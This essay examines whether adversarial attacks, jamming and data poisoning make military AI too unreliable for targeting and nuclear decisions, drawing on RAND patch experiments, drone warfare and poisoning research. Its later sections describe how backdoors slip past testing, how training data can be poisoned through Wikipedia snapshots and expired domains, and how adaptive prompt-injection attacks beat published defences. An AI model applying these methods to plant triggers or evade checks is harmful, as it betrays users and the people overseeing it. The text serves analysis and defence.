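# Do adversarial attacks, spoofing and data poisoning make military AI too unreliable for high-stakes use?

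## What the attacks are and how the case against military AI runs

Adversarial attacks on military AI are an enemy's attempts to make an armed force's machine-learning systems produce wrong outputs, or none. The enemy may paint a pattern on a vehicle, broadcast a false navigation signal, jam a radio link, or add doctored images to a model's training data. The question for armed forces is whether systems that an opponent can deliberately break should have any role in deciding whom to kill or how to respond to a nuclear alarm.

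The question is already practical because the US military uses AI across its commands. The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 to search drone video for objects of interest. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, told The Wire China that every US combatant command now uses the software that grew out of it. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps opened the software to all of its commands in October 2026. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, cites a Pentagon request for $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control, plus $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems.

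### From training data to a fielded system

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, from a handful in the simplest models to hundreds of billions in the largest. Its rules come from training rather than from a programmer. An algorithm runs labelled examples through the model, such as photographs marked "tank" or "truck", measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), stresses that this process cannot separate the patterns developers want from the ones they don't. If most of the tanks in the photographs stand on sand, the model may learn to associate sand with the label "tank".

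The finished model then becomes one part of a larger system. Sensors feed it data, other models may check or combine its output, and a person may accept or reject the result before anything happens. Lohn gives the example of a self-driving car in which one model processes video, another processes laser or radar data, and a further model combines them. If a sticker on a stop sign makes the video model read it as a 45 mph limit, the car may still stop because the laser picks up crossing traffic. So fooling one model does not necessarily defeat the system. An attacker may also bypass the model and attack the sensor or the radio instead.

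An enemy's access to a military AI system depends on how the system is used. In targeting, image-recognition models detect military objects in pictures. A US Army article, DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield*, describes Maven as a "digital spotter" that flags enemy vehicles in surveillance video for human analysts. According to Agence France-Presse's *War, accelerated* (2026), Maven also draws on satellite imagery and troop intelligence and recommends strike options. Kraus recounts that, with Maven's help, one American corps passed 267 targets to Ukraine on its busiest day. A person approves each detection, though one officer described doing so in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept."

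In drone guidance, the model runs on board the aircraft and steers it or finds the target. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported on a Swedish drone that did this using a map that people had drawn. An analysis from the Hoover Institution distinguishes language models from target recognition by their interface, which lets an officer ask a question in plain language and get an answer from a mass of data. Manson told The Wire China that US forces were using AI from Anthropic, a maker of language models, in operations in Iran in 2026.

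Maven and the officer's language model are decision-support systems, which give information or recommendations to a person who decides. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself.

### The attacks and where they strike

An evasion attack changes what a trained model receives so that it errs. Security researchers call an input crafted for this purpose an adversarial example. Lohn made one from a photograph of Healy Hall, the best-known building at Georgetown. A common image-recognition model gave the label "castle" with 85.8% confidence, a fair guess, since its makers had given it no category for universities. He then ran a program that worked out which tiny change to each pixel would raise the model's score for "triceratops", made the changes, and repeated the procedure. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, the program looks for the x′ that maximises

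p(triceratops | x′), subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

where ε is a limit too small for the eye to notice. To a person the two pictures look the same. The model's answer for the altered one was a triceratops, with 99.9% confidence. The code took at most 20 lines and ran in about a second. Pictures suit this kind of attack because every pixel is an input, so a great many imperceptible changes can all push the answer the same way.

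Lohn had an exact copy of the model, so this was a white-box attack, one made with full knowledge of the target. He compares it to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against others of its type. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such knowledge. Lohn writes that the doctored picture would probably mislead other models too, but that it is harder to force a particular wrong answer, such as "triceratops", without a copy. He also edited the image file directly. An enemy in the field usually has to alter the object itself, for instance with an adversarial patch (a printed or painted pattern computed to make a model err), and the pattern has to keep working despite the effects of distance, angle, weather and the camera. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied these obstacles in experiments it published in 2022.

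Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first cases to 2006 and 2008, against software for detecting computer worms and spam. The attacker need not break into anything. Lohn describes someone who releases a harmless program that resembles a piece of malware, waits for an antivirus model to learn that such code is safe, and then releases the malware. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The model may pass every ordinary test until the trigger appears. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, a small square of white pixels makes the model give whatever label the attacker wants.

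Prompt injection is an attack on language models. The attacker puts instructions in text the model will read, such as a captured document or a web page, so that the model follows them. This works because the application combines outside text and its designer's instructions into a single prompt.

Spoofing and jamming are electronic warfare techniques that don't require either side to use AI. Spoofing feeds a sensor or receiver false signals that it accepts as real, such as fake satellite-navigation signals. Jamming drowns out a signal with noise so that a receiver cannot use it. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used, and it can arise without any enemy action.

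| Threat | Where it strikes | Does it exploit the learned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training data | Yes, by corrupting what the model learns |
| Backdoor | Usually training data; later the input that carries the trigger | Yes |
| Evasion | The model's input | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads | Yes |
| Spoofing | The signal | Not necessarily; it fools ordinary receivers too |
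| Jamming | The signal or communications link | No |
| Distribution shift | The model's input | It exposes the limits of the learning, with or without an attacker |

Real cases, such as decoy tanks, fit the table less neatly. In a US exercise in late 2020, soldiers and Marines used commercial satellite imagery and algorithms to find an inflatable tank, standing in for a real target, at Fort Liberty and passed its position to a missile unit, according to Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System*. If an enemy had put the decoy there, it would technically have counted as evasion, because it would have been an attack on the model's input. But using a decoy requires no knowledge of the model, and the decoy may well fool a human observer too.

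Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes Russian decoy drones made of foam and wood, with a lens that gives them roughly the radar signature of an armed drone. They draw expensive interceptors whether or not any AI is involved. Maurin calls their effect on automated classifiers a proposal, "not an observed result", even though he runs a company that makes decoys, and he adds that a system trained on confirmed fakes will recognise them. Decoys are good evidence that deception works in war, but much weaker evidence that machine learning is especially easy to deceive.

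The case of the jammed drone is simpler, because noise cuts the radio link between pilot and aircraft and no learned model has failed. Manson told The Wire China that jamming in Ukraine led to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and that it has also become the argument for autonomy, since planners do not expect cables to work in a war over Taiwan. So jamming, which people often list among the weaknesses of military AI, is one of the main reasons for putting more AI on board. A drone that finds its own target no longer needs the pilot's link, but it depends on an image model that the enemy can try to deceive.

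Maven's early models learned largely from drone footage of the Middle East. In the Philippines, against a green background, their accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine they could not recognise objects in snow or tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30%. The scores began to recover after the Americans collected new satellite images and had the models retrained. Manson told The Wire China that this took time, which an army may not have in the opening days of a war.

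Nobody attacked the models in the snow. Engineers would say the models had some reliability, since they worked often enough under stated conditions, but little robustness, which is the ability to keep performing when conditions change or an enemy chooses the inputs. An enemy who knew about this weakness could exploit it just by waiting for winter.

### How the worry entered nuclear strategy

RAND studied AI and nuclear stability as part of Security 2040, a research initiative on the risks that new technologies would bring over the following two decades. RAND warned in a 2018 brochure, *Perils and Promise Over the Near Horizon*, that AI systems giving advice on nuclear launch decisions "could be hacked, tricked, or manipulated", and that people might trust them too much.

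The study behind that warning was *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018). It drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants, including AI researchers, nuclear-security specialists and officials. Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they heard into camps. "Complacents" doubted that AI could do anything destabilising by 2040, partly because they expected it would never tell real launchers from decoys. "Alarmists" thought it might be capable enough to upset the nuclear balance, and some would not entrust any part of nuclear decision-making to an algorithm. "Subversionists" focused on an adversary's ability to trick it.

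AI's vulnerability to subversion could reduce or increase the risk of nuclear war. Nuclear powers hide missiles on mobile launchers so that some will survive a first strike, and one workshop group, mostly nuclear specialists, concluded that AI could find them. A second group, which included a prominent machine-learning researcher, disagreed, arguing that most learning techniques are inherently open to manipulation, so a state could exploit this to keep its launchers hidden. In that case fragile AI makes the world safer, but it becomes dangerous if a state believes it can blind the AI that would warn its enemy of an attack, because striking first then starts to look possible. At the last workshop, policy practitioners considering how to defeat a launcher-hunting AI suggested attacking its sensors and communications "rather than the AI itself".

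The workshops also considered an AI adviser, not connected to the weapons, that would counsel leaders on escalation in a crisis. Many experts feared that an adversary could subvert even a very capable adviser by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. Geist and Lohn note that altering pixels is easy, whereas misleading a nuclear adviser through its inputs might mean moving forces in a particular pattern or issuing statements in a particular order. They think this is possible "at least in principle". An AI would also have no nuclear exchange to learn from, though they point out that human advisers have the same problem.

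Nuclear warning systems were fragile long before machine learning. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, a popular account of the study, opens in 1983, when Soviet computers reported five incoming American missiles. The satellites had picked up sunlight on cloud tops. The duty commander, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and because the technicians could not find them on radar. Radar and a sceptical officer made up for the satellites' mistake, much as the laser does for the car at the doctored stop sign.

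Geist and Lohn concede that simulated attacks are fully effective only if testers can imagine everything an enemy might try. They call this an impossibly tall order, but add that every military system faces it. Workshop participants agreed that the riskiest period would come just after AI made a new capability possible, and expected the danger to shrink with time and technical progress. But Strout (2019) reported in *The 3 major security threats to AI* that Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, put the share of AI spending that addressed such vulnerabilities at under one percent.

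### The argument from fragility

Put together, these worries make a case against using AI where mistakes cost the most:

1. Enemies can make fielded AI fail.
2. Defences cannot remove the weakness.
3. High-stakes uses, such as choosing whom to kill or advising on nuclear launch, need more reliability than that weakness allows.

Therefore, armed forces should not use AI for them.

To single out AI, the case against its military use has to rest on failures that come through the learned model: evasion, poisoning, backdoors, prompt injection, and distribution shift that an enemy exploits. Enemies can certainly make fielded AI fail by jamming its link, but they can do the same to a piloted drone, so an argument that counted jamming would apply to any weapon that needs a radio.

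The claim about defences is also ambiguous, because it may be true of a model but false of the system around it. Lohn judged in 2020 that defenders of models were losing, but he put his hopes in redundant components and human oversight. Deciding how much reliability is enough also requires a standard, which could be the certification levels that engineers use or the record of the people whom the AI would assist or replace. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's own team had no human baseline to compare its algorithms with.

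The Alarmists at RAND's workshops lean towards the argument. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations, reaches the same conclusion about autonomous weapons, which it wants banned. Lohn treats the weakness as something to manage and wants policymakers to weigh the risks against the benefits in each case rather than prohibit machine learning.

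## What deception and jamming have done in tests and in war

Lohn needed about a second to alter a picture of Healy Hall so that an AI classified it as a triceratops, but he could edit the image file. A tank crew hiding from a drone can only change what the camera records. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, including Lohn, examined how much harder that is. In its scenario, a US force searches for one valuable enemy asset using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted voice traffic. AI screens the data because people can examine only a small part of it, and people check whatever the AI flags. The enemy tries to make the AI miss the asset.

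### RAND's experiments

Zhang and colleagues first measured how much an enemy gains from knowing the model. They trained a simple classifier on a public set of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as cars, dogs and ships, and it labelled 73% of new pictures correctly. With a perfect copy of the model (a white-box attack), they altered the pixels to increase its error and cut its accuracy to 8%. With neither its design nor its training data (a black-box attack), they had to train a stand-in and compute the changes on that, but accuracy still fell to 18%. Random guessing would score 10%. Secrecy therefore preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy, although they suspect that the pictures were so alike that any stand-in would have resembled the original.

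That attack was entirely digital. For a physical one, the team drove a Jeep around a property in the California desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They computed adversarial patches against object detectors, which must locate objects in a large scene as well as label them, and printed the patches at up to four feet square. They put some on the Jeep and others on the ground along its route.

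The patches worked very well when the team pasted them into existing images. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the technical paper on the same tests, reports mean average precision, a score that rewards a detector for putting a box in the right place with the right label. On pictures of a Humvee, the larger patch cut the score from 71% to 2%, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 71%. But recall, the share of real vehicles the detector still finds, only fell from 77% to 73%, so in this case the patch mostly caused false alarms rather than hiding the Humvee.

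The patches did much less outdoors. Zhang and colleagues report that they disturbed the detectors only when the drone was below about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. Hartnett and colleagues could not find "a single frame in which the patches worked as intended". The two accounts are probably compatible. In the examples of success at 100 feet, the detector drew boxes around two objects instead of one, which is an error but did not hide the Jeep.

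The problem seems to have been the size of the patches. Printing did not cause it, since the patches still caused false detections when the team photographed them close up with a phone. Shrinking a digital patch by about a tenth removed its effect. One detector had learned from satellite pictures in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponded to something 48 metres across, but the team had printed it at 1.2 metres. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an enemy might have to paint patches the size of football fields, which would suit only targets that rarely move.

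The attack could have been stronger, though. Designers usually toughen a patch by simulating changes of size, angle and light while they compute it. Hartnett and colleagues simulated only changes of size, and for only one patch. They also trained their detectors at low cost, on images that did not closely match the desert.

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a very good patch would not hide a moving vehicle from video. Suppose it beats the detector in 99% of frames. The detector then succeeds once in every 100 frames on average, and at 30 frames a second that is

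100 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3 seconds

between correct detections. They think a clever algorithm could join these glimpses into a track. By the same reasoning, the chance of at least one detection in t seconds is 1 − 0.99^(30t), which reaches 95% after ten seconds.

The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, according to a note in the study. But neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so a patch that fools the detector in one will usually fool it in the next. If successes and failures came in ten-second blocks, the same 99% would mean one block with detections roughly every 17 minutes, and the vehicle could be gone by then. The actual interval depends on how quickly the view changes. The view changes more often for a drone that circles or climbs than for one that hovers, and a small change in size was enough to defeat RAND's own patches.

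For radar, the team simulated corner reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes that show up as bright spots. Adding one to the centre of each vehicle cut a detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, while scattering them at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. Retraining is therefore a promising defence if someone notices the trick, and reflectors are at least conspicuous.

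Voice recognition was easier to disrupt. A speaker-identification program was right 82% of the time on Mandarin recordings. A sophisticated attack, which adds faint noise computed to deceive a model, reduced that to 70%. Plain static reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. Even a 10% cut in the sampling rate, which listeners cannot hear, significantly reduced accuracy. The sophisticated attack was at a slight disadvantage, because its inventors designed it to fool transcription software rather than speaker recognition. Still, an enemy could sometimes break a learned model with just a crude change to the signal.

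RAND's main remedy is to combine sensors, since a printed patch does not fool radar. But its own case study shows that poorly combined sensors can fail too. In 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software reclassified her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact, and discarded her previous path each time.

The study covered only hiding, which is its largest gap. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for later work, though they note that false targets could overwhelm the people who check detections. An autonomous weapon may have no such check, so a decoy or doctored pattern could draw fire onto the wrong target, with the legal consequences of a wrongful strike. RAND's patches were also better at creating false detections than at suppressing real ones. The result is therefore good evidence that hiding a vehicle from overhead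 AI is difficult, but little evidence about whether an enemy could make the AI detect vehicles that aren't there.

### Printed patches seen from the air

Du, Chen and colleagues, a team in Australia, had already attacked a detector more successfully in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). They put printed patches on the roofs of real cars and filmed them from a building at 40 metres and a drone at 60 metres, both higher than RAND's 100 feet (30 metres). The patches were slightly smaller than RAND's largest. The team also tested patterned strips laid on the ground around a car.

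Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, return to these patches with new digital tests. Their physical results match the table that Du and colleagues published, which they cite in the caption, so the 2026 paper doesn't add a second field trial. Both papers measure the detector's "objectness" score, its confidence that there is an object at a given spot. If s is the score without the patch and ŝ the score with it, the two measures are

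average objectness reduction rate = average of (s − ŝ) ÷ s

objectness score ratio = average ŝ ÷ average s.

The reduction rate suits digital tests, where researchers can compare the same picture before and after the attack. Outdoors, the light and camera angle never repeat exactly, so the ratio compares averages over separate videos. A strong attack gives a high reduction rate and a low ratio.

In Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips around the car cut its score to 14% of normal, and a roof patch cut it to 27%. Outdoors, roof patches worked better than strips. On the street, they left the cars with 20% to 34% of their normal score, compared with 43% and 75% for the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips' effect depends on their exact position relative to the car, while a roof patch moves with it. In the car park, the figure for roof patches ranged from 21% to 75%, depending on the car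 and the light.

A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the detector's threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a car that normally scores 0.9 is missed at a quarter of its score (0.23) but still detected at three quarters (0.68). Simply covering part of the car also affects detection. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut mean average precision from 56% to 20%, and the computed pattern cut it to 6%, so most of the loss came from covering the roof at all. Du and colleagues did not print random patches for their outdoor tests, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from the computed pattern.

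In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) count an adversarial decal as successful only when a model misses a vehicle that it had found without the decal. They then subtract the success rate of an ordinary decal of the same size. In a simulated city, the adversarial pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points to the success rate against four object detectors. Models that label every pixel of an image were more vulnerable, and the pattern added 60 points against one of them. Against another of these models, with the camera almost directly overhead, the attack succeeded 69% of the time at a height of 19 to 30 metres and 4% of the time at 50 to 63 metres.

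They then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match the simulation. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded. With no successes in 21 attempts, the highest true rate that the data still allow, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133.

The real success rate could therefore be as high as 13%, and the simulation had predicted 12%, so the test cannot show that printing ruined the attack. Shrestha and colleagues also warn against applying the limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

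| Physical test | What the designers computed the patch for | Height | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues; Hartnett and colleagues | Existing overhead images from other places | Up to 120 m | No hidden Jeep; some disturbance below about 30 m |
| Du and colleagues | The same street or car park, from the same height | 40 m and 60 m | Cars kept 20% to 75% of their normal score |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Many simulated views of several vehicles | Equivalent to 21–49 m | 0 successes in 21 attempts |

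These teams used different detectors and different definitions of success, but preparation probably explains much of the disagreement. Du and colleagues computed their patches from hundreds of pictures of the place where they would use them. Shrestha and colleagues found in simulation that a patch made for a single picture succeeded on all 24 pictures they tried, while their general-purpose decal succeeded on 42% of the same pictures. An enemy who knows the model, the site and the camera's height is in a much stronger position than one who doesn't, so patches are more plausible for a parked aircraft under regular surveillance than for a moving vehicle.

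### Somersaults, tyres and wooden rocket launchers

Troops have also fooled AI with simpler methods. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, describes one test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent several days training a robot to detect people by having Marines walk around it. They then challenged eight Marines to reach the robot without being noticed, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

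The Marines knew nothing about the model's parameters. They guessed that it had learned what walking people look like and did something else, deliberately causing a distribution shift. The AI also did worse than a person would have, since a sentry would notice giggling from a box. But this is an anecdote about a prototype, and engineers could have added somersaults to the training data the next day, though they would have had a harder time predicting what opponents would try next.

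Russia may have tried to fool computer vision by putting car tyres on its bombers. Satellite pictures from 2023 showed tyres laid across the wings of parked aircraft, and some observers took them for crude armour against drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered another explanation: many computer-vision models have trouble recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. A human analyst would still recognise the bomber in the same picture. Moore's explanation makes the tyres a plausible evasion attack, but it doesn't show how often they worked.

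Decoys often fool human analysts too. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine's wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, after drone operators spotted them and passed on their positions. People made that mistake without using machine learning. Replacing people with AI would make matters worse only if the AI fell for more decoys, and neither RAND's experiments nor the patch studies compared AI with people.

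### Jamming and the move to onboard AI

Electronic attack in Ukraine has had its biggest effects on systems that don't use machine learning. Excalibur, an American artillery shell, steers by satellite navigation. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research institute, told a US House subcommittee in March 2024 that 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, and that the rate fell to 6% after six weeks as Russia adapted its electronic warfare. The drop shows that an enemy can make a precise weapon unreliable, but it is evidence of a weakness in satellite guidance rather than in AI.

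Small attack drones are also vulnerable to jamming. A pilot steers by watching video from the drone, and jamming can cut the link just before impact, when the drone is low and close to the defenders. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target while the link still works, and a model on board then tracks the target in the camera's image and steers the drone into it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of successful attacks from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%. On those figures, a unit would need fewer than two drones for each hit, down from five to ten.

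Bondar's comparison isn't a controlled trial, and the figures could reflect units saving their better drones for easier targets or better pilots. More recent evidence shows wide use but doesn't isolate the effect of the AI. Ruzic (2026) writes in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that Bumblebee drones, which can finish an attack autonomously, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions for Ukraine by spring 2025 and thousands more since. He also cites a Russian claim of a 77.7% hit rate by mid-2024 for the Lancet, an attack drone with autonomous targeting. That figure comes from the side that fires the drones and doesn't separate attacks that relied on the AI from those that a person guided throughout.

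Even if these figures are heavily overstated, they help explain why jamming has pushed armed forces towards onboard AI. American planners expect the same conditions. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Daniels (2026) advises US forces to assume they will have poor connections or none in most future operations, and points to autonomous systems that can keep tracking a target after losing contact with their operator. He also wants the military to test AI in battlefield conditions that were absent from its training, roughly as the Marines did with DARPA's robot.

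Onboard AI gives the enemy a reason to attack the image model instead of the link, and the patch experiments are less reassuring here than they are for surveillance. The patterns became less effective with height, but an attacking drone descends into the range where they worked best. Still, the target grows rapidly in the camera as the drone dives, which makes it harder for a pattern that works at only one size to fool the model. The drone also often approaches at a slant. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the decal's success rate against one of the pixel-labelling models fell from 29% near the vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees, although the angle made no clear difference to the object detectors, which the decal rarely fooled anyway. None of these experiments flew a camera into its target, so it is not known how well patches would work against terminal guidance.

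### Hiding against finding

*Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, an Australian defence paper, sums up AI's near-term usefulness as "find and fool". Machine learning picks hidden objects out of a cluttered background faster and better than people do, but this ability is not robust. Each side therefore has reason to search with AI and to deceive the other side's AI.

RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, published in January 2026 by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, treats hiding versus finding as one of four basic competitions that AI could change. The others are quantity against quality, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. The paper advises the US military to look for uses of AI that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Geist, one of its authors,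 also co-wrote the 2018 study of AI and nuclear war, in which experts disagreed about whether AI would expose hidden missile launchers or whether their owners could trick it. The 2026 paper treats deception as something American forces should practise as well as guard against. This makes it more urgent to test decoys, which RAND's 2022 experiments left out.

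## Poisoned data and whether defences can keep up

Patches and decoys target a model that has already been trained, but an enemy who can tamper with the training data may be able to choose in advance which mistakes the model will make.

### How a backdoor gets past testing

Suppose an attacker slips a few hundred pictures into the training data, each showing a tank with a small yellow mark and labelled "truck". The model can match those labels by treating the mark as a sign of a truck, whatever else is in the picture. It still labels other tanks correctly because they don't have the mark.

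An ordinary test doesn't reveal the backdoor, because it measures the share of correct answers on pictures that developers held back from training. The backdoor can lower that score by at most the fraction of those pictures that contain the trigger. This fraction is normally zero because the developers don't know the trigger, so a larger test of the same kind won't help.

Attackers can tamper with training data through public websites. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes how researchers demonstrated this in 2023. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself on a schedule, so false text inserted just before a copy is made stays in that copy even after volunteers correct the site. The researchers estimated that an attacker could reach at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents this way. For about $60, they could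 also have taken over expired web addresses that supplied 0.01% of a large training set.

### 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), so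 the poison made up

250 × 1,680 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

of the largest model's training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training. There, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless fault, though, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the defender can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to an attack. Anthropic adds that the attacker's main difficulty has always been to get documents into the training data, rather than to write enough of them.

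A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a more dangerous backdoor can survive later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that issue commands on a computer. When the trigger was ordinary text that could occur in the victim's own files, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller models. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they scored as well as clean models on ability tests.

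Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look more dependable than it is. If the chance of success were 8% on each try, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93.

The average success rate per try could therefore be as low as about 8%. That is enough for an attacker who can wait for many users to meet the trigger, but not for one who needs a particular system to fail at a particular moment. The poison also totalled about 100 million tokens, far more than the 420,000 in 250 documents. The attack still worked sometimes when poison made up only 0.0005% of the training text, or about 500,000 tokens.

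### Poisoning and military systems

No one has publicly documented the poisoning of a fielded military AI system. Hershkovitz thinks the danger to armed forces is serious, but none of the memorandum's four main cases is military. They are a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages, the 2023 demonstration, a Russian propaganda network that plants links in Wikipedia, and a laboratory study of drug doses. Hershkovitz also cites the doctored stop sign, an example of evasion rather than poisoning.

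Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about AI in general in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI. This was a research programme on backdoors, run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. They write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", and their detectors found no coordinated attack in public collections of models. This is only weak evidence that military systems are free of backdoors, because a good backdoor causes no errors until someone uses it, and an armed force that found one would probably keep it secret.

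Attackers have a harder time getting access to military image models than to chatbots. *AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on poisoned military object detectors, cites the strict security around both data and cameras. It adds that testers would notice if poisoning made a model fail on a whole class of objects, so a backdoor triggered by a patch is more plausible. But securing the files does not control what the enemy puts in front of the camera. The National Academies, in a study of testing for US Air Force AI, warn that camouflage and deception can poison training data even when cyber defences are strong. For example, an enemy could leave decoys where drones will film them and hope that analysts label them as real.

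Language models are more exposed to poisoning because armed forces get them from companies that train on public text. Hershkovitz argues that an adversary can therefore influence a classified model without breaching a classified network. The US Army's software chief warned that an adversary might also target the military's own training data (Breaking Defense, 2024). *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, 2026) considers data corruption as a military strategy in its own right.

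TrojAI's teams developed two main ways to find a backdoor in a finished model. One looks for unusual statistics in the parameters, which is quick but works best on small models. The other searches for an input that triggers the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing power, but it was probably the most successful method in the programme's contests. Reese and colleagues consider such methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models, because there are too many possible triggers. They also consider complete removal unsolved, because a developer can weaken a backdoor but can't be certain that it has gone.

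### Training a model to resist

Researchers have studied evasion for longer, and they have a standard way to score defences against it. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker can make any change to each picture within a fixed limit, such as a maximum change per pixel. Testers can't try every alteration, so they run a set of strong attacks, and a better attack may later lower the score.

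The main defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss L, a measure of error. Adversarial training minimises the expected worst-case loss:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i,

where f_θ is the model, x a picture, y its correct label and δ the alteration. For each picture, the program searches for the most damaging change within the bound, then adjusts the parameters so that the model does better on the altered version. This makes training several times more expensive.

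Defences have improved slowly. A common benchmark uses CIFAR-10, the set of tiny pictures that RAND used, and lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%. Aleksander Madry and colleagues reached about 46% robust accuracy in 2017. By 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 73.7%, with 93.7% accuracy on clean pictures, where ordinary training can exceed 99%. They predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power developers used. They estimated that human accuracy would level off there too, because some permitted changes make a picture no longer match its label.

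The best of these models still failed on about a quarter of the pictures. It may fail more often in military use, because an enemy using paint doesn't have to keep its changes within 3%. Lohn notes that a defence against one kind of small change can fail against another. For instance, a defence that limits the average change per pixel can fail against an attacker who limits the maximum instead.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic who has broken many published defences and co-wrote both of the language-model poisoning studies, is pessimistic about progress. In a February 2025 paper, he and three colleagues wrote that progress had been slow even on toy problems such as resisting small changes to pictures. They argued that language models raise problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate, and warned that another decade of work might not produce meaningful progress.

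Tests of prompt injection support that view. In October 2025, Carlini and another group tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted to each defence beat most of them over 90% of the time. Developers have done better by combining safeguards. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that an adaptive attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against its Claude Opus 4.5 model in a web browser, and said that this was still a meaningful risk. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an enemy who planted 100 hostile documents would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

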